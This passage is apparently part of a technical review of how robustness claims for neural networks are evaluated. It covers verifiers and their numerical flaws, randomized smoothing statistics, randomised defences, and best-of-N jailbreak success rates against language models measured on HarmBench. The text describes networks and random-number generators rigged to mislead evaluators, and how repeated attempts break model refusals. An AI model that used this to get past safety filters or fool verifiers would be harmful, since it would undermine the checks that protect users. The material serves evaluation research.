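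The organisers of each benchmark choose the networks, budgets and images, and some leave out images that are easy to prove safe or easy to attack. The 94% figure therefore doesn't mean that a verifier can settle the same share of images on an ordinary network. The largest network, an ImageNet classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only one pixel. The image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The two vision transformers have at most 76,000, while the ViT-B/16 in the earlier attack experiments has about 86 million. The chatbot safety benchmark verifies a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes numerical summaries of sentences as input, not the language model that produces those summaries.

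One benchmark comes from six networks trained for provable robustness. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the verifier proved a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network robust on 66.04% of images and left 6.58% undecided, so the network's robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version, it proved 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided, for a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

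Extra computing time may not resolve such comparisons. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) cut the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100. This reduced total verification time for one training method from 1,311 hours to 208, but the best trade-offs they found between ordinary and certified accuracy did not change.

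The norm also affects what a verifier can prove. Many verifiers track a separate range for each value, which suits an ℓ∞ budget but encloses an ℓ2 ball in a much larger box. In 3,072 dimensions, the box's corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps more of the ball's shape. For a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 8/255 and 150 seconds per image, it proved 61.5% of images robust, compared with 24% for β-CROWN. PGD gave an upper bound of 75.5%, so 14% of images were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. On one MNIST network trained to respond weakly to small changes, the proved share and PGD's upper bound were both 84.5%.

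### The case for attacks

Evaluators have no practical way to prove robustness for most models in use, but an attack at least produces failures that anyone can check. Evidence also suggests that, on networks small enough to verify, strong attacks find changes close to the smallest that causes a failure. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared the smallest failing change found by a pool of attacks with the exact minimum. The two differed by less than 1/255 on about 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images.

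Better verifiers sometimes confirm an earlier attack result. In 2021, Wang and colleagues proved one MNIST network robust on 70.5% of 200 images, and PGD gave an upper bound of 76.5%. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports 76.0% proved for the same network, so PGD had missed adversarial examples on at most 0.5% of the images. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) raised the proved share for a larger CIFAR-10 network from 46.5% to 54.5%, but the attack's upper bound is 65.0%. We don't yet know whether the remaining gap of 10.5 points comes from a weak proof or a weak attack.

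This evidence comes from networks small enough to verify exactly, and the attacks may do worse on larger networks or on models with gradient masking. The 976 images that PGD missed show that a large error is possible even on a small network.

Where both methods work, researchers combine them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) first runs AutoAttack on each correctly classified image. If the attack fails, it runs a series of increasingly strong and compute-intensive verifiers, ending with α,β-CROWN. A successful attack shows that an image can't be proved safe, so no verifier is run on it.

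### Numerical errors in proofs

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation, and the order of operations can differ between machines. In the hand-worked network, the worst margin is exactly zero at a budget of 29/30, so rounding could determine the label at that budget. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

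Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and behave differently once deployed, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. Someone has to design such a network on purpose, so the result matters most when the evaluators don't trust the supplier. In an honestly trained network, rounding is mainly a problem for proofs with very small margins.

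Earlier editions of the competition allowed a failing input to violate the constraints slightly, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to stay exactly within the budget. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but its answer doesn't overturn another tool's proof.

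Verifiers can also contain programming errors. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one case for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. One benchmark contains failing inputs that its designers made hard for PGD to find, which can expose tools that falsely claim to have proved safety even when attacks find nothing. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof of safety that a separate program could check.

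## Randomized smoothing: certificates estimated by sampling

Verifiers have to follow a network's internal calculations, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing only runs the network on noisy copies of an image and counts the labels, so it works on a classifier of any size. Because the guarantee is estimated from a random sample, it has a small chance of being false. It also applies to a new classifier built from the original, and the original stays as fragile as before.

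### From noisy copies to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, which they call the base classifier. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to such noisy copies.

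Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this most common label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every altered image whose ℓ2 distance from the original is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16.

The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a small change δ, the whole cloud moves with it, but most copies in the new cloud could also have come from the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier's probability of giving the original label would fall the most. That classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and its probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91 for a change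 of length 0.5, to 0.63 for a change of length 1, and to one half at 1.16. Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, whatever its architecture.

No method can derive a larger radius from p alone, but a particular network may be robust far beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives every possible input the same label, even though the formula gives a certified radius close to zero.

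### The certification algorithm

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluators estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound p_L on p from the count.
4. If p_L is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_L). Otherwise abstain.

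Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the lowest value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability above the error level ζ. The bound is computed from the exact binomial distribution and exceeds the true p with probability at most ζ. Cohen and colleagues set ζ to 0.001.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the chosen label. The lower bound is 98.90%, and the radius is 1.145, slightly below the 1.16 that an exact probability of 99% would give. If 990 of only 1,000 copies agreed, the bound would be 97.6% and the radius 0.99. The radius for this image would also vary with the seed, with a standard deviation of about 0.006 for 100,000 copies and about 0.04 for 1,000.

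The evaluators need new copies in step 2 because a label that wins one sample by luck will look too strong in that sample. Suppose two labels each have a probability of exactly one half, so any positive radius is false. With 1,000 copies, a label needs at least 550 votes to get a radius. A label chosen beforehand reaches 550 about 0.09% of the time, which is within the error level. If the evaluators instead pick the winner from the same 1,000 copies, either label can reach 550, and the chance of a false certificate doubles to about 0.17%.

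A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because the guessed label will usually get less than half of the votes in step 2 and the algorithm will abstain.

The algorithm also abstains when a label is clearly the most common but has less than half of the votes, because it treats all other labels as a single rival. If the top label has a probability of 45% and the runner-up 20%, a formula that uses both probabilities gives a radius of 0.36σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends this formula especially for large σ, where the votes spread over more labels. Evaluators who use it have to bound several probabilities and divide the error level among them. Cohen and colleagues kept the simpler rule because, in their experiments, most of the remaining votes usually went to one runner-up.

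### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even if all n copies get the same label, the evaluators can't conclude that p is 1. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then ζ^(1/n), which sets a ceiling on the radius. At an error level of 0.001 the ceilings are:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
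| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling on the certified radius by only 55%. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ requires about 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an approximation of how much certified radius is lost on average with any given number of noisy copies, so evaluators can work out beforehand how many they need. More copies take longer to process. With 100,000 copies, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used. At that speed, certifying the 5,000 ImageNet images in RobustBench would take more than six days.

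A larger σ raises the largest radius that can be certified without requiring more noisy copies, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. The noise is already much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while the certified radii are below 2. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

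### Certified accuracy curves

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it for four classifiers on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| σ | Ceiling | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
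| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

Certified accuracy cannot increase from left to right in any row, because each image gets one radius and counts only at values up to that radius. An image with a radius of 0.8, for example, counts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 but at no larger value in the table. A new seed would change the accuracies slightly, but they still could not increase with the radius. By contrast, measured accuracy under attack can increase with the budget if the attack starts afresh at each budget.

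Certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero once the radius exceeds the largest that sampling can certify. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 noisy copies of an input can't certify a radius above 0.95, so certified accuracy falls from 25% at a radius of 0.75 to zero at 1.0. The zero doesn't mean that anyone has found inputs that fail at that radius.

In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound is too cautious here. When the true p is above ζ^(1/n), the bound is never too high, even though the evaluators had accepted a 0.1% chance of error. He instead draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and uses it to shorten the interval so that the error probability is exactly ζ. If all 1,000 copies agree, the bound becomes (ζ/w)^(1/n), which gives a radius of 2.50σ for w = 0.5 and 2.83σ for w = 0.01,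 compared with 2.46σ under Clopper–Pearson.

This gain makes the radius depend on one more random draw. When w is below 0.001, the radius has no limit under the formula, so an evaluator who redrew w a few thousand times could certify almost anything. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator draws w once for each image and keeps the result.

As with PROSAC, a threshold on risk can favour an inaccurate model. Suppose at most 10% of images may have a correct prediction that some change of length 0.25 could overturn. The drop in certified accuracy from r = 0 to r = 0.25 is an upper bound on this worst-case risk, ignoring the few images on which the algorithm abstained. The drop is 23 points for σ = 0.12, 16 for σ = 0.25, 11 for σ = 0.5 and 6 for σ = 1. Only the classifier with σ = 1 is shown to meet the requirement, and it mislabels more than half of all images without any attack.

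Reducing the curve to one number makes this problem worse. Many papers report the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. A classifier that labels every image a cat is right on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, and noise never changes its answer. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, its average radius is 0.38σ, so raising σ increases the average without reducing accuracy. The average also depends heavily on the number of copies, so the same models may rank differently in two papers that use different numbers. Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of p over the test images instead.

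### Error for one image and for a whole test set

The error level of 0.001 applies to each image separately. If an image isn't robust at radius r, the algorithm certifies it at r with probability at most 0.1%. The chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of such images. For 500 non-robust images, it could be as high as 39%, and for 10,000, nearly 100%.

Evaluators who need every certificate to hold at once can apply the Bonferroni correction, as *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) does for models that make many predictions together. With 10,000 images and an overall error level of 0.001, each image gets an error level of one in ten million. This lowers the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

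A claim about certified accuracy can hold even if some certificates are false. The number of false ones will be small compared with the test set, and Cohen and colleagues derive a lower bound that allows for them. For the 61% in the table at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the certified accuracy on those 10,000 images is at least 60.8%, with an error probability of 0.1%. They also certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, for which the bound is 48.0%. The sampling error from the choice of test images is larger, since 500 images give a 95% interval of about 4.4 points on either side.

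Like PROSAC's error level, the 0.1% doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are false. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the algorithm certified about 800 correct predictions out of 10,000 images. If nearly all the other images lack robustness at that radius, the guarantee allows about nine false certificates on average, or just over 1% of those issued. The actual number is probably much lower, because an image has a noticeable chance of a false certificate only if its true radius is just below 1.5.

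### Testing a radius chosen in advance

A safety requirement usually specifies one radius r, so the evaluators only need to know whether p is above Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, this threshold is 69.1%. If 95% of the copies agree, a few dozen of the 100,000 are enough to show that p is above the threshold.

Evaluators can't recalculate the Clopper–Pearson bound after every copy and stop when it exceeds the threshold, because the bound limits the error only for one calculation at a sample size fixed beforehand. Suppose the true p is exactly 69.1%, so claiming a higher value would be false. The observed share fluctuates around 69.1% as copies come in, and each check is another chance for the bound to exceed 69.1% by luck. An evaluator who keeps sampling for as long as necessary will eventually reach the false conclusion. Evaluators also can't add more copies and test again if 100,000 turn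 out to be too few, because the first test has already used up their error level.

Voráček replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − ζ. One version checks only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on copies, with an error level of ζ/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th check. These levels never add up to more than ζ, however long the sampling continues.

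In the other version, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on whether each copy will get the chosen label. The odds are fair if p equals the threshold. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. If the gambler does so by betting on the label, the evaluators can conclude that p is above the threshold, with an error probability of at most 0.001 however often they looked. In the example with a threshold of 69.1%, if every copy gets the chosen label, the gambler reaches 1,000 after 25 copies. A single test would need only 19, but it wouldn't let the evaluators check after every copy.

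Voráček compared both versions on CIFAR-10 with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn and splits the error level equally among the four attempts. These are the average numbers of copies per image:

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four planned attempts | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Checks at powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
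| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

At a radius of 0.5, betting needed about a quarter as many copies as the earlier method and less than 1% of the usual 100,000. The time per image fell by less, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. An image whose p is very close to the threshold can take a very large number of copies, so evaluators need to set a maximum and count the image as not certified if it is still undecided at that point.

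A sequential test gives a yes or no for each image at one radius, so it doesn't show how the share of certified images changes with the radius. If the evaluators repeat the test at several radii with fresh noise, a borderline image could fail at 0.5 and pass at 0.75, so the share of certified images could rise with the radius. Calculating the answers for all radii from the same noisy copies of each image prevents this.

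*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which extends smoothing to systems that act over many steps, requires evaluators to fix the stopping rule, the number of steps and the event they want to certify before they draw any samples. If the lower bound is then below the target probability, they can't certify anything, even against an attacker with a budget of zero.

### When the noise is wrong

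The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise. If the noise has a different distribution, the evaluators estimate the wrong probability, and sampling more noisy copies makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that someone who controls the random number generator can exploit this sampling to inflate the certified radius. They made small changes to a widely used generator and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images. The strongest manipulation multiplied one image's radius by 81 and raised the radius by more than half on 28% of the images they compared. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard randomness tests missed manipulations of this kind at their default settings, because they check the raw bits and not the Gaussian noise generated from them. Changes that were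 harder to detect had smaller effects.

The attacker needs access to the evaluators' software or hardware, so this is mainly a risk when a supplier provides both the model and the testing platform. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found that machine learning frameworks have no common policy on seeds and often lack statistical checks on their random numbers. Some set the seed from a fixed string or the system time. A supplier that knows the seed in advance could train a model on the exact noise the evaluators will use, so the evaluators should choose the seed after receiving the model. Prabhu and colleagues also built RNGGuard, a tool that finds and replaces calls to insecure generators in a program.

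Rounding errors can invalidate these certificates, just as they can invalidate a verifier's proof. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give a case where the certified radius is 1.26 but an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.8. After rounding, a noisy value can still reveal information about the original value, which a specially designed classifier can use. Their corrected procedure runs at nearly the same speed as the uncorrected one and gave very similar radii for the ordinary image classifiers they tested.

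### What the certificate covers

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that classifier, which also needs sampling to make a prediction. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image for a quick prediction, which took 0.15 seconds. The system abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. The certificate guarantees that the majority label won't change within the certified radius, but it doesn't guarantee a clear majority. An attacker can therefore cause more abstentions without leaving that radius, by choosing a change that leaves the correct label with just over half of the votes.

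The radius also holds only for the ℓ2 norm. RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 permits changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, and even at a radius of 1.5, the best classifier in the table has a certified accuracy of 14%. On an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 norm of up to about 12, above the maximum certifiable radius of 3.81 for σ = 1.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failing input. A successful attack on the smoothed classifier gives an upper bound, which limits how much robustness the certificate can miss. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' attack found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images, and within twice the radius for 53%. For the other 47%, the nearest failing input may be further away, or the attack may have missed it.

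If an attack appears to succeed inside the radius, the certificate may be one of the rare false ones, or the attacker may have misjudged the smoothed classifier's label, which the attacker also has to estimate by sampling. Running the classifier on many more noisy copies of the altered image would usually show which happened.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Et Tu Certifications* that adversarial examples can have large certified radii. A certificate shows that the prediction is stable around the image the system received, which an attacker may already have altered. Published certificates can also help attackers, who can skip the region where the prediction is certified not to change. An attack that used this information reduced the median size of successful image changes by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping certificates confidential, which would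 make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

### Cheaper certificates and wider coverage

Several methods try to avoid the thousands of noisy copies by predicting the radius. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) reports that its learned predictor overestimated the sampled radius on about a fifth of test images, by roughly 30% on average, so its predictions are not certificates. *RRISE* (2026) also estimates the radius with a surrogate model. It notes that the alternatives, such as stopping early or using fewer copies on easy images, still have to run the model on noisy inputs each time.

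*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the network runs with a calculation. It treats the network as linear around the image, calculates how noise would spread through it, and samples from the resulting approximate distribution of label probabilities. This was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing on small devices. The paper applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to these samples and describes the result as a formal guarantee.

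However, the bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the gap between that distribution and the real one. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image. Evaluators would need a separate bound on the approximation error before treating these radii like those from direct sampling.

*LipNeXt* (2026) instead extends deterministic certificates, which have no sampling error, to models with billions of parameters. It argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate would need far more noisy copies. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because when all copies agree, lowering the error level from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. A more serious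 drawback of smoothing is that it needs thousands of runs per image.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to attackers who can change several kinds of input. It certifies a safety filter that checks a picture together with its text, since the two may be harmless separately but harmful together. Separate certificates for the picture and the text don't give a joint one, because each holds only if the other input stays the same. An attacker who changes both could stay within both limits and still change the filter's decision.

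Their joint certificate has one budget for the number of changed words or word pieces and another for the ℓ2 change to the picture. Certified accuracy can't rise as either budget grows. The filter flags an input when its smoothed score exceeds a threshold τ well below one half. With the text held fixed, the radius for the picture is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). At τ = 0.1, an input with p = 0.5 gets a radius of 1.28σ, while majority voting would give it none. Lowering τ increases the radius but also makes the filter flag more harmless inputs.

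## Repeated attempts against models that answer at random

The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues draws new noise for every prediction. If the correct label wins the vote only narrowly, the classifier can label an image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. An attacker who keeps resubmitting the image needs only one wrong answer. Language models that choose their words at random have the same weakness.

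### Fresh noise gives a persistent attacker new chances

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If a randomised classifier labels the image correctly with probability q, it does so N times in a row with probability q^N. When q is 0.99, the classifier is correct on all 100 of 100 tries only 37% of the time. A classifier that reuses the same noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

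The randomised classifier does better on images where the fixed noise happens to produce a wrong label, because it is sometimes right while the deterministic one is always wrong. The two have the same accuracy on a single try, averaged over images and the choice of noise, but further tries lower only the randomised classifier's accuracy.

To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split the results into groups, and counted the most common label in each group as one prediction. Groups of 100, the number Cohen and colleagues used for quick predictions, gave 1,000 predictions per image, enough for a good estimate of q. The deterministic version used the same noise for every prediction. At every group size, the randomised classifier became less accurate than the deterministic one as the number of tries grew.

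Fixing the noise stops only exact repetition, since the attacker can still submit slightly different images. It also weakens the smoothing guarantee, which assumes that the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns could look for an image that fools those particular copies. In practice, though, the fixed and random versions had the same robust accuracy against PGD once each prediction used about five noisy copies, so the defence seems to get its robustness from the vote and not from being unpredictable.

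Randomness also makes a defence harder to evaluate, because the attack has to follow gradients that change from run to run. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Lucas and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 88% for the original version, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% when it always used the same one. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point gap between the original and the single-pattern version could be robustness provided by randomness, or the attack could have been too weak to overcome the noise.

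Later results support the second explanation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports an attack on the same kind of defence using exact gradients, which earlier evaluators had often approximated to save memory. At each step, the attack averaged the gradient over 20 random runs of the defence, a technique called expectation over transformation. Robust accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images fell to about 42% at a budget of 8/255.

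### Averaging over the defence's randomness

A defence that answers at random will fail without any attack if it is tested often enough. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that adds noise to one of its internal layers, takes 100 votes and rejects the image if no label gets enough of them. They point out that repeated testing is likely to get even an unaltered image rejected at least once. They put the chance that an image counted as correct gets a wrong label in each evaluation at 0.45%. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is 36% over 100 evaluations and 99% over 1,000.

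An attack with many restarts evaluates a randomised defence many times, so it can appear to succeed merely because of an unlucky random draw. Addepalli and colleagues avoided this by drawing the noise once and reusing it throughout a series of attacks on an image. With the noise fixed in this way, ten restarts of PGD lowered robust accuracy only from 54.61% to 54.57%.

Du and colleagues instead define the defended classifier by its average. If T(x) is the randomly purified image and f gives the classifier's scores, the official prediction is the label with the highest score in

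F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

The average over infinitely many runs can only be estimated, so each attacked image was saved and put through the defence 50 times. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one run per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50. The standard deviation across trials fell from 5.4 percentage points to 1.7.

Retesting the attacked images matters most when an attack stops at the first wrong answer. The reported robust accuracy of a diffusion defence under an earlier attack, DiffAttack, was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack on their own sample of images and tested each resulting image 50 times, robust accuracy was 61.57%. They attribute such gaps to evaluations that count the first random failure as a successful attack.

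Stopping early can also make a defence look more robust than it is. AutoAttack's version for random defences accepts an altered image after one wrong answer, according to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). If the evaluators then test that image again, the defence may well classify it correctly, and the attack may have passed over a stronger example. The paper's corrected version evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that the defence classifies least accurately.

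A model can seem robust when its predictions are averaged over many runs and still fail under repeated attempts. Suppose an altered image has a 30% chance of getting a wrong label in each run. The average prediction will usually be correct, so the evaluators count the model as robust on that image. But if the system runs the defence once per answer, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong label. The averaged figure describes a system that averages many runs before each answer.

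### The attack success rate within N attempts

ASR@N treats attempts at a request like restarts on an image, so one harmful answer within N attempts is enough. If p_i is the chance that one attempt at request i succeeds, then for m requests and independent attempts,

ASR@N = (1/m) · Σ [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^N ]

The true ASR cannot fall as N grows, because any request that succeeds within N attempts also succeeds within N + 1, but estimates made from separate sets of attempts can fall. Suppose 40 of 100 requests succeed with probability 0.05 per attempt and the model always refuses the rest. The true ASR is 25.7% at N = 20 and 28.9% at N = 25. If evaluators make 20 attempts per request for the first estimate and 25 new ones for the second, the second estimate will be lower about 18% of the time.

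Using the same attempts for every N prevents this. With n attempts at a request and c successes, the evaluators can calculate the share of all possible sets of N attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from n. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the formula estimates a 49.2% chance of success within 20 attempts. Putting the observed rate of 3% into 1 − (1 − p)^N instead gives 45.6%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The first formula works only up to N = n, so 100 attempts can't give a direct estimate of ASR@1000.

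### Why the curve departs from 1 − (1 − p)^N

As with restarts on images, the formula holds for each request but not for the average success probability. Suppose a third of the requests succeed with probability 0.3 per attempt, a third with probability 0.01 and a third with probability 0.0001:

| Attempts N | True ASR@N | Formula with the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 66.4% |
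| 100 | 54.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 69.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 87.7% | over 99.9% |

The easy requests break within a few attempts, and the curve then depends on the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to N^(−a) for some fixed a, if the density of per-attempt success probabilities p is proportional to p^(a−1) near zero, and under mild conditions only then. This is because the requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and with this density their share is proportional to N^(−a).

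Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on jailbreak data for 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Several commercial models had the required concentration of very small success probabilities, and their curves followed power laws. Llama 3 8B showed neither pattern. Every request succeeded against it within the attempts allowed, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

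### The SABER model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this connection to predict success rates at large N from a small test. Their method, SABER, appears in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. A Best-of-N attack makes N separate attempts and succeeds if any of them works.

SABER assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

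p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

Here, a and b are the paper's shape parameters α and β, renamed because α already stands for the risk threshold. If a is below 1, many requests have success probabilities close to zero.

A request with success probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this term simply replaces b with b + N. The average survival probability is therefore a ratio of two Beta functions B, the integrals that normalise these densities:

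1 − ASR@N = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) = [ Γ(a + b) / Γ(b) ] · [ Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N) ]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N the last ratio is close to N^(−a), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − c · N^(−a), with c = Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)

Under the same model, the next attempt on a request that has already survived j attempts succeeds with probability a/(a + b + j). With a = 0.4 and b = 4, this probability is 9.1% at the first attempt and 0.38% after 100 failures. It falls because the easy requests have dropped out, not because any request has become harder.

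To estimate a and b, the evaluators make n attempts at each request and find the values that best explain the numbers of successes. They could put both into the formula, but Feng and colleagues usually got better results by anchoring it to the measured ASR@n. Dividing the formula for N by the formula for n removes c:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^a

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and a is 0.4. At N = 1,000, the unbroken share is 40% times 0.1^0.4, or 15.9%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is about 84%. With a = 0.3 it would be 80%, and with a = 0.5 it would be 87%.

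Success rises faster with more attempts when a is larger. One passage in the paper wrongly says that a small a makes risk grow rapidly and keeps the number of attempts needed modest. By the paper's formula, an attacker who starts from an ASR@100 of 60% needs about 18,100 attempts per request to reach 95% if a is 0.4, but only about 1,350 if a is 0.8.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests. They combined three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges, which gave 12 cases. In each case they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, predicted ASR@1000 from them, and repeated the draw five times.

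The comparison method estimates each request's success probability p_i as the observed share of successful attempts, then calculates the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. It therefore treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break. But a request with a true success probability of 0.002 has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

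SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for this method. The 1.66 is the mean of the 12 individual errors, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. Another passage gives 1.8 for SABER and 9.4 for this method, for the same numbers of attempts. SABER's error is much lower in every version.

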